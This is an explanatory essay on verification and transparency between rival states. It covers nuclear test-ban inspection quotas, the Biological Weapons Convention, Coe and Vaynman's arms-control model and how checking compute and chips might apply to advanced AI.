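# Transparency and verification between rival states, in arms control, biological research and artificial intelligence

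## What is verification, and why would a state want to be watched?

Verification means checking whether a state keeps a promise it has made to other states, most often a promise to limit a weapon or do without it. It became a central problem of diplomacy during the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. One school of thought about national security holds that verification is worth the loss of secrecy, because a state is safe only when it can see what its rivals are doing, and they will not allow that unless they can look too. Governments have mostly acted on the opposite belief. Biological research and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are hard cases for the argument, because dangerous work in both fields looks much like ordinary work.

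Suppose two rival states cannot see into each other's laboratories. State A hears that State B is studying a lethal virus and starts a vaccine programme, which requires growing the virus. B's spies report the virus but not the vaccine. B had also only wanted a vaccine, but it now hires more virologists and moves the work behind a military fence, which makes A more suspicious. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The steps a state takes to defend itself look to its rival like preparations for attack, the rival responds in kind, and both end up less safe.

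*The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay on why states negotiate over weapons, ties the dilemma to weapons that favour the attacker. It also sets out a competing explanation of war, in which some states are simply more aggressive than others. The value of openness depends on which explanation is right. Inspecting each other's laboratories should calm A and B if both are merely frightened. But if B is building a weapon, an inspection would confirm A's fears, which is useful to A and gives B a strong reason to refuse inspection.

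States sometimes escape the spiral by agreeing to hold back together. The standard definition of arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave in 1961, is all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only a little more common than wars between states. But each party would do better still if it cheated while the other kept its word, and a state can often develop a new weapon in secret. A government that wrongly trusts its rival may end up worse off than if it had armed from the start.

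### The basic terms

People use "transparency", "monitoring" and "verification" almost interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion. The 1958 to 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests include an example of each.

Transparency means making a state's activities visible to others, whether or not an agreement requires it. In January 1963 a Soviet diplomat gave his American counterpart a list of 73 permanent seismic stations in the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meetings. No treaty required him to do so. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary or politically agreed exchange of information meant to reduce suspicion, with nobody judging compliance. An agreed yearly exchange of such lists between the two sides would have been one.

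Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement does. Under a test ban, for example, seismic stations would record every sizeable tremor. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping a specific commitment. Seismologists would judge whether a particular tremor was an earthquake or a forbidden explosion.

Their answer will often be "probably an earthquake", and governments then have to decide how to respond to that uncertainty. This is the political judgement of compliance. In the spring of 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested that the West might sign a ban with imperfect checks and withdraw if it came to suspect the Soviets. President Eisenhower had the same seismic data, but the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he thought this imprudent because world opinion would make the right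 to withdraw very hard to use.

States can gather the information themselves or ask for access. National technical means are the tools a state uses to monitor another without its help, such as satellites and signals intelligence. On-site inspections are visits to a facility by foreign or international inspectors, either scheduled in advance or allowed on demand. Inspectors usually start from declared facilities, the sites that a state has reported under an agreement. A state that was cheating carefully would use an undeclared site, and the list of declared ones would not help inspectors much in finding it.

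Managed access is inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the agreement, for instance by covering equipment or fixing the inspectors' route. Kennedy (1963) offered an early version in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. The Soviets would be allowed to take any reasonable precaution against spying while driving inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor, as long as the inspectors could confirm they were in the right place and examine it freely.

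Such rules exist because inspections can harm the security of the state being inspected. Vaynman points out that intrusive monitoring catches violations sooner and more often but also gives an adversary information it could use in a later conflict. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told colleagues in 1988 that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections they demanded against the effect on their own security. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Political scientists have since built a formal model of it.

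The trade-off is steeper for some technologies than for others. Many are dual use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and her colleague Tristan Volpe compare such technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily one can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and so how much an inspection of it exposes. An essay in War on the Rocks borrows their comparison of a missile silo with a fermenter. A silo is large, fixed in place and unlike anything else, so it is easy to identify, and inspecting it exposes little else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets, so its military use is harder to identify and an inspection exposes more.

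### Bohr's open world and Eisenhower's open skies

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was the best-known early advocate of safety through openness. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, learned in England of the British-American project to build an atomic bomb, and spent the rest of the war urging both governments to consult their allies before anyone used it. After years of private appeals had failed, he made his argument public in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), which included long extracts from his memoranda.

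Bohr's argument began with the power of the atomic bomb. He expected that bombs would soon become easier to produce, that any large industrial nation would be able to build them, and that the lasting danger to everyone might then outweigh the first country's advantage. He wanted to prevent a secret arms race. That would require openness on a scale no government had ever accepted, with full access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, industrial and military. Bohr knew that states would concede this much only in return for a guarantee of common security. He thought the leading country should make the first offer early, because an offer made after the race had started would look like coercion.

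Niels Bohr's wartime memoranda treated openness as part of an arrangement to control atomic energy. By 1948, with the United Nations talks on atomic energy stalled, he had come to think that openness had to come first, because states that knew so little about each other would never trust one another enough to sign anything. He told the American secretary of state that even a rejected offer would do some good, since a government that refused would seem to admit that it lacked confidence in its own cause. In 1950 he declined to join the Stockholm Appeal for the abolition of nuclear weapons because it did not start from a full exchange of information, according to the historian Finn Aaserud, whose account appears in NDTV's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*.

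Bohr was confident in inspection partly because making bomb material takes such special efforts that, he wrote, controllers with a right of supervision would have a fairly easy job. He did not claim the same for other fields, though he warned in the same letter that medical science, too, had created means of "extinguishing life on a terrifying scale". He also admitted that dropping the barriers would demand more of closed societies than of open ones. He thought goodwill could ease this difficulty, but it was nearly the whole of the Soviet government's objection.

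Five years later, at a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet delegates that the two countries give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft fly over and look. The plan became known as Open Skies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected it at the buffet that evening. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes his answer as "100 percent negative". He said the exchange would do nothing for disarmament or security and would only let both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had.

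Khrushchev had a point, because an overflight that reassures an anxious neighbour also gives an enemy's bombers their targets. The bargain was also lopsided, since the Soviet Union had hidden far more. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, made the same observation in his *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, saying that the Soviets had closed off great areas of their country and that ordinary intelligence methods could not see into them. Satellites soon could, and both powers were flying them by the early 1960s. Both came to tolerate being photographed from orbit, which did not require them to let anybody in, and American Heritage describes them as having accepted Open Skies without ever signing it.

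### Three inspections or seven

Underground nuclear tests were harder to verify, because satellites could not show what had caused a tremor. In 1958 a conference of experts from both blocs concluded that a network of monitoring stations, backed by inspections where necessary, could verify a ban on all tests (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Within months the Americans had doubts. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, reported in the spring of 1959 that about 1,500 earthquakes a year might need checking, up from an earlier estimate of 20 to 100. He added that a cheat could, in theory, muffle an explosion to a tenth of its normal signal or less.

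More tremors of uncertain origin meant more grounds for inspection. Khrushchev told Macmillan that, with some 2,000 earthquakes a year to choose from, the West could find a plausible excuse to send a team anywhere it wanted military intelligence. Macmillan suggested a ceiling on the number of visits, and from then on the two sides argued about what that number should be.

The two sides disagreed even about what the quota should be based on. In *Telegram Supnu 401 From Geneva*, sent by Villard, the American delegation reported to Washington that the Soviet negotiators rejected any link between the quota and the number of unidentified tremors and called the quota's size a political decision. The American answer, in the background paper *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, was that any quota must rest on scientific facts and the capabilities of the detection system.

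The American figure then fell. It was 20 inspections a year in August 1960, against a Soviet offer of three, according to a chronology in Time. In December 1962 Kennedy described a recent cut from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten, and said he had hoped the other side would make an equivalent move. By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven. Khrushchev had meanwhile withdrawn his three, complaining of "NATO spies", and then offered two or three again. He wrote that he did so purely for the sake of agreement, since he considered inspection unnecessary. He also believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already offered him two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the conversations took place without an interpreter.

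Better seismology explains some of this movement, but a CIA memorandum suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. On 6 February 1963 William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, briefed John McCone, Dulles's successor as director of the CIA. McCone's note of the meeting, the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), records Foster's estimate that the Soviet Union had 40 or 50 unexplained tremors a year, and that other intelligence might rule out up to half of them. Official policy called for ten inspections, but Foster thought six would be acceptable.

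A simple calculation shows the difference between three inspections and seven. Suppose that 24 tremors a year remain unexplained, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they always recognise a test when they visit one. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 12.5 per cent chance of finding it (3/24), and seven would have a chance of about 29 per cent (7/24). If six of the 24 were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 60 per cent with three inspections and 91 per cent with seven. These figures are only illustrative, because real inspectors would have chosen better than at random and would sometimes have missed a test. But they are consistent with what Foster told McCone, that the Soviets could probably get away with one or a few small tests, but that a meaningful series would be discovered. Seismologists could estimate how much doubt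 each quota would leave, but a president had to decide how much was acceptable.

McCone was not persuaded. He objected that Foster was relying heavily on intercepted communications, and that the Soviets could stop the interception by laying land lines. He feared a treaty that would halt American weapons development without guaranteeing that Soviet development also halted.

In a March letter to Kennedy, reproduced in a second State Department *Editorial Note*, Macmillan described a "deadlock based upon the question of number" and suggested a compromise of about five inspections. When the negotiators met in Moscow in July, Khrushchev refused even one. He compared American assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and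 under water, where outsiders could detect them without entering the country. Underground testing continued for another three decades. Khrushchev's last-minute refusal suggests that the gap between three and seven inspections was never the only obstacle, and the parties had not settled how inspections would work either. But neither side had scientific proof that its number was right.

### The two fields

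The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins (poisons made by living things) "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms or set numerical limits on quantities. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and an army may study it to protect its soldiers. The same culture becomes illegal if its owner intends to use it in a weapon or holds far more than peaceful work could require. The convention has no standing body of inspectors, for both technical and political reasons.

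No treaty limits advanced AI, so the terms used here come from engineering. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights by processing enormous quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Inference means using the model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both run on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that provide power, cooling and fast connections between the chips.

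Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Engineers roughly estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips can train the model in about 17 days, while 100 would need nearly five years. Anyone who wants to train such a model quickly therefore needs a large industrial plant, which a rival can look for.

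It is harder to know what a cluster of chips is being used for, because the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, as War on the Rocks observes. In this respect it is more like a fermenter, which also has many uses, than a missile silo, which has one. One proposed remedy is attestation, in which a device produces a signed record of what hardware or software ran on it. Such a record might show how an operator had used the chips without revealing how it trained the model. The trained model itself is easily carried. At two bytes per weight, the one in the example takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

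## Does a state become safer when it can check on its rival?

The case for openness builds on the security dilemma. Its strongest version traces the arms race to its cause in four steps.

1. No world government can enforce a promise or stop an attack, so each state has to see to its own defence.
2. Its government cannot see everything its rival is building. Asking does not help, because a peaceful rival and an aggressive one would give the same answer.
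3. Preparing for a threat that turns out not to exist wastes money, while failing to prepare for a real one could cost the state its independence. A careful government therefore plans for something close to the worst case.
4. It arms, and its rival, reasoning in the same way, does too.

Checking breaks the chain at the second step. If A's government can see that B is not building the weapon, it has much less reason to plan for the worst. If B does start building, A finds out early enough to respond. B knows this, so it has less reason to start. A does not have to trust B. Some people conclude from this that a state is safe only when it can check on its rivals.

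Much of this reasoning follows *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), in which the political scientist Robert Jervis compared rival states to the hunters in a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters hold their positions, they will trap a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts his companions may chase the rabbit, and one who suspects that they doubt him has even more reason to.

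Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows this kind of planning in practice. Its author was considering a railway from Quetta to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia alone built a line there, Britain would be much worse off. If both countries built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. He therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that the memorandum's author never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

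Jervis thought inspection can ease the security dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers, although even a perfect system cannot guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful. Inspection is enough to reassure two states that both prefer mutual cooperation to cheating, as the hunters do in the stag hunt game. If state B would rather cheat while state A keeps its word, A also needs a way to make cheating unprofitable.

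### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the security dilemma leaves open the more basic question of why two rational governments would fight at all. War harms both sides, so they would do better to work out roughly how a war would go and settle on those terms.

He gives the example of two states dividing $100. They can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fear of each other does not explain why they would fail to agree on such a split.

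Fearon found two convincing explanations for war. One is private information combined with a motive to mislead. If each state is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could share information about their forces, but each might get a better bargain by misrepresenting its own, so neither can trust what the other says. The other explanation is a commitment problem. Both states prefer some bargain to war, but at least one would have a reason to break it later, and nobody can force that state to comply.

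Inspection helps most with the problem of private information, because A no longer has to rely on claims by B that might be false. It helps less with the problem of commitment, because inspectors can report that B has kept its promise so far and can detect a breach sooner, but they cannot bind B's next government.

### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked Fearon's question about weapons instead of wars. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, though in principle rivals could reach the same political results by bargaining, without paying for the arms. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can show that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it.

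Their model has a state A, which might monitor, and a state B, which might arm. In each period the two divide something worth 1, such as the benefits of a disputed territory. A can make B an offer, or it can take costly action against B, such as invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. B can spend money trying to get a new weapon. Under an arms control deal, B agrees not to try, and A offers it a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and both behave as they would have without it.

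Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so that A has only its spies and its national technical means. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τc(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[Wn − Vp]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ (delta) is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of effort gives B the weapon.
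- τc (tau) is the probability that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, while B is closed to inspectors.
- k is what one period of effort costs B.
- S is the surplus, the total value that the two states save by keeping the deal instead of returning to arming or conflict.
- Wn is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapon. A would have to offer B at least this much to keep the peace.
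- Vp is what B gets if A catches it and punishes it.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, the likely gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is B's expected penalty. The most A can offer B for good behaviour is S, because A would do better to abandon the deal than to give more. B loses S if its attempt succeeds, since A then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

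In an invented example, δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 4 and Wn − Vp = 10. Receiving 1 in every period for ever is then worth 20 in total (1 ÷ 0.05), so a breakdown would waste a fifth of everything at stake, and a weapon would gain B half of it. The temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.75. The penalty is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τc) × 4 = 0.38 + 3.42τc. The deal holds if τc is at least 0.37 ÷ 3.42, so A's intelligence services must catch cheating with a probability of at least about 11 per cent per period.

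That figure is surprisingly low, but B would need ten periods on average to get the weapon, so A has roughly an even chance of catching B before it succeeds if B keeps cheating.

The threshold depends on the technology. If B's chance of success in each period doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, A needs to catch cheating about 31 per cent of the time. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state already proficient in nuclear technology, which needs closer monitoring because a secret programme there could succeed quickly. They add that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, since cheating on the ban would change the balance of power more.

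### A deal with inspectors

If A's own intelligence falls short of the threshold, B can make up the difference by opening itself to inspection. The first condition keeps its form, with τo, the probability of detection when B is open, in place of τc. S and Vp may also change, because A could now punish B while its inspectors' knowledge was still fresh. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. They add a second condition, the security requirement:

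1 + δWo − k + δ[λWn + (1−λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

Wo is what A could expect from a conflict that it started while B was open to inspection. Vc is what B could expect if it shut the inspectors out, tried to arm and failed. The 1 on the left-hand side is the value of the current period. The rest of that side adds up what each state could get by abandoning the deal, A by exploiting what its inspectors had learned and B by shutting them out and arming. The right-hand side is the total available to share. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of that total will keep both states in the deal.

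The same invented figures show how the two requirements interact. Suppose that without a deal the states would fight, leaving A with 10 of the total of 20 and B with 6. The 4 lost in the conflict is the surplus S, and a newly armed B could expect 16. The security requirement then limits Wo to about 13.2, so inspections may improve A's prospects in a conflict by at most about 3.2.

Suppose also that A's intelligence services would catch cheating only 5 per cent of the time, which is too low for a deal without inspectors. A modest inspection scheme might raise this to 15 per cent and shift 1 unit of conflict value from B to A. Both requirements would then hold, so the states could make a deal.

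Now suppose the weapon is small enough to hide on any military base. Searching the bases raises detection to 20 per cent, but it also shows A where B is weak, which shifts 4 units in A's favour. A's prospects rise to 14, above the limit of 13.2, so A would do better to attack than to keep the deal. The search also fails the transparency requirement. A stronger A will concede less to B, which makes the weapon more attractive to B and raises the necessary rate of detection from 11 per cent to about 22. A lighter search might shift only 2 units, which is safe enough, but it would still fail if it detected cheating only 10 per cent of the time, less than the 16 per cent A would need. Neither search supports a deal, even though a deal would save both states money.

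Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon. B could accept inspections as thorough as A liked, because they would not make B less secure. So uncertainty about B's weapons persists only because A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. In Fearon's terms, a commitment problem on A's side keeps B's information private.

The trade-off is worse when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to something harmless, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. To check a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a bomb, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly. To check a ban on turning existing material into bombs, they would search many military bases for a small activity that could pass for ordinary explosives testing.

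In principle, neutral inspectors who reported only whether B was complying would avoid the problem. But this would work only if A trusted them to report a violation and B trusted that none of them were spying for A.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman assume that A may miss cheating but never mistakes compliance for cheating. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because A may punish B even if B complies. This could be a large omission for technologies with many innocent uses.

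### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers tried to limit several kinds of weapon at once. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. They did not provide for inspections, and there was little demand for them. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. A French delegate said it was difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". The British Admiralty accepted that espionage would miss small excesses in tonnage, but thought these hardly mattered because it would soon notice a large one.

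No such treaty covered armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained reserves, so outside observers could not tell how strong a rival might soon become. Inspectors inside the country could have judged this better. Allied officials had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both the British and the French believed that the supervision had worked. France insisted on inspections in any agreement on land or air forces, because it had no other way to be sure that Germany remained weaker.

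Britain refused to accept inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The stocks were dangerously low, and that was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth. American officials similarly worried that Japan might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

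These documents are good evidence that governments worried about exposure, but weaker evidence that the worry decided the outcome. Britain and France also disagreed about Germany. Jervis notes that the French saw it as the greater threat throughout the period, while the British were more hopeful about conciliation and so had less reason to accept the risks of inspection. The comparison between ships and aircraft is more persuasive, because the same governments were negotiating in the same years and agreed only where they didn't need inspectors.

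However, Germany and Japan abandoned the naval treaties after political changes at home, even though battleships were no easier to hide than before. Good monitoring had made the limits possible, but they also depended on governments continuing to want them.

### What secrecy protects

Britain kept secret how little it had, for reasons unrelated to cheating. Coe and Vaynman reach the same result in theory in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which models two rival states, A and B. When the states have no deal, everyone in the model knows that B is trying to arm, so B gains nothing by hiding it. B still keeps inspectors out, because what they learned would help A in a conflict and lead A to offer B less. Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors in the 1990s similarly. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of a violation.

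They also assume that a state will publish anything it can prove and would benefit from publishing, with or without an agreement, so inspections will mostly reveal what a state has good reason to hide. This is a problem for Niels Bohr's belief that openness would itself create confidence, because while some of what B conceals would reassure A, some would show A how to win.

A state can also benefit from concealing its strength, or simply from keeping its rival uncertain. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that a nuclear crisis over Ukraine might convince Russian officials that they benefit from American uncertainty about Russia's arsenal. A government that takes this view will resist inspection even if it does not intend to cheat.

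Inspections can also strengthen mistaken fears if the inspectors find something ambiguous and officials in A already believe the worst. Jervis describes a 1949 Senate exchange in which Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, defended the treaty that created NATO. Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was itself a sign of guilt. Officials who think this way would see a fermenter in a vaccine factory as one more reason for suspicion.

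States can also make the opposite mistake. In the 1930s British leaders wanted to avoid repeating the spiral they blamed for the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. They might have learned about his aircraft factories from more inspections, but their main mistake was about his aims.

Governments change their minds about how much secrecy they need. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that early in the Cold War Soviet leaders feared openness partly because it might weaken the system's authority at home, but that by the mid-1980s they were less worried. Egel and Vaynman also warn that more transparency is not always better, because domestic pressure for more access than an agreement needs can sink it.

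### Is checking the only way to be safe?

The word "only" is too strong, even within Coe and Vaynman's model. If the new weapon would gain B 6 units instead of 10, the temptation to cheat falls to 0.37. The penalty is 0.38 even if A has no chance of catching an attempt in progress, because B would still lose its reward once the finished weapon appeared. The penalty exceeds the temptation, so the deal holds without any monitoring. States need to check on each other most when a secret weapon could change the balance of power before anyone could respond.

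Jervis made the same point more generally, arguing that a state that can survive being cheated does not have to react to every ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not safely wait and see. Strong defences and forces that can survive a surprise attack can provide some of the security that inspectors do. Friendship can too. Once Hitler was in power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed.

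Checking is not sufficient either. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even perfect monitoring leaves state A no better protected if state B decides to arm, because A sees the attempt at once but responds no faster than it would have without a deal. The deal benefits both states by saving them money and reducing their risk for as long as it lasts.

A narrower and more defensible version of the claim is that if two states are hostile, and one could secretly gain a decisive advantage, they cannot safely hold back unless each can check on the other. This version might still cover both biological weapons and advanced AI.

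### Rivals that want different things

Some critics think verification is a secondary problem. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China want to replace it and their weapons serve that aim. He thinks greater transparency would not persuade either country to accept an order it dislikes. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States, for example, could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France but does not need one.

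Conflicting aims cannot be the whole explanation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, whatever A or B gains in the dispute, the other always loses, but they can still make a deal because both want to avoid the cost of arming. Egel and Vaynman add that states have signed agreements when relations were tense as well as when they were good, and that negotiators do not need to trust each other as long as both sides see some benefit.

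But Trachtenberg's argument is stronger if it is about how much the two sides would save. A government that expects to win an arms race, or cares little what the race costs, has less to gain from stopping it. If S in the worked example falls from 4 to 2, the necessary rate of detection rises from 11 per cent to about 33 per cent. So a deal between more determined rivals needs better monitoring. Trachtenberg supports his reading of Russian and Chinese aims with official statements, military build-ups and a record of Soviet and Russian violations. These are evidence of hostility, but they do not show that both governments would always refuse a limit that saved them money or reduced the danger to them.

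Weisiger also argues that negotiators can work out how to inspect each other only after their leaders have decided that they might want an agreement. He thinks the leaders of today's great powers do not feel the danger as their predecessors did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. They also worry that a government that seems eager for arms control will have to make concessions elsewhere to get it.

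Vaynman (2026) argues that adversaries are most likely to reach an agreement when they become less sure about each other, which usually happens because of political upheaval, such as a new leader or public unrest. The kind of agreement depends on what the adversaries previously believed about each other.

States that expected each other to behave well may have relied on an informal understanding, since monitoring has drawbacks and they saw no need for it. When a change of government makes one of them less predictable, they hedge by writing the understanding down and adding light monitoring, such as regular reports. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement at all. If upheaval gives one of them reason to think its rival may have changed, it may risk a deal, but only with intensive monitoring in case the rival has not. Vaynman uses "uncertainty" to mean something close to even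 odds. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival is likely to cheat will sign nothing, but one that is only 50 per cent sure might accept an agreement with inspectors.

Vaynman's opening example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. That September, President Reagan met his advisers to decide how much verification to demand, and they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. The two sides signed the treaty in December. Vaynman thinks their doubts about each other probably helped them reach agreement, although she has little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders concluded about Reagan.

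If she is right, a government as certain of its rival's hostility as Trachtenberg is will not negotiate seriously until something makes it less certain. But a new leader in B does not by itself change what inspectors would see there, and the trade-off can still rule out an agreement that both governments now want.

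## Which agreements between rivals have been verified, and why those?

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear missiles. They were also discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but those talks produced no agreement. Mistrust is a poor explanation for the difference, since the same two governments conducted both negotiations. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) looks for the explanation in the technologies themselves.

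They compare technologies by distinguishability and integration. To judge distinguishability, or how easily a rival can tell military use from civilian use, they look at four things:

- **Appearance.** A warship's guns and armour set it apart from a freighter, but a microbe looks the same in a vaccine plant and a weapons laboratory.
- **Production.** Some military and civilian versions come off the same equipment, while others need separate factories.
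- **Deployment.** Armed forces may keep the technology in places where no civilian would.
- **Speed of conversion.** If it takes a long time to turn the civilian version into a weapon, a rival has longer to notice.

Integration depends on how many jobs the technology does and how cheaply its owners can add more of it. Suppose two states ban armed drones and inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors might learn the weak points of other military drones built from similar parts. They would see how many drones the country could build in a war, and which factories to bomb. They might also copy a power system that a competitor at home would want. Inspectors would learn much less at a uranium plant, where they would see almost nothing about the owner's tanks or ships.

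In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability increases how much monitoring state A needs, and high integration increases how much monitoring harms state B.

### Four combinations and 24 technologies

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement. Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Inspections expose a lot, but states can manage with few of them. Warships, aircraft, tanks |
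| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Inspectors must look closely, but they expose little else. Nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone": inspectors must look closely and would expose too much. Cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this scheme on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some technologies changed over time, so they counted 29 cases. For each case, they judged the two properties, then looked at whether states had reached an agreement and what had worried the negotiators.

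Only two cases, long-range missiles and early satellites, were both easy to identify and narrowly used, and both produced treaties. Another sixteen were easy to identify but widely used. States agreed to limits in many of these, either by relying on their own intelligence, as with the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, or by restricting where inspectors could go. The Korean armistice, for example, allowed inspectors to count weapons only at named ports of entry.

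In six cases, the technology's military uses were hard to tell from its civilian ones, but it was not widely used. Nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons produced agreements, while early firearms, early long-range rockets and hypersonic vehicles did not. The remaining five cases were in the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used. The only agreement among those five was the Biological Weapons Convention.

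The most persuasive evidence comes from long-range rockets and satellites, which both changed category around 1970. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans therefore stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed their first limits.

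Limits on weapons in space became harder to verify. In the 1960s American officials were confident that they could recognise an orbiting bomb, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without providing for verification. But later spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle included on the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve the problem, but that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

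Other developments could also explain the missile treaties. By the 1970s the Soviets had caught up in nuclear forces, and both sides had better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the balance of forces made a deal more attractive but no easier to check. They also cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised differences between the rockets, not better cameras. The estimate is good evidence of American thinking, but weaker evidence of why the Soviets agreed.

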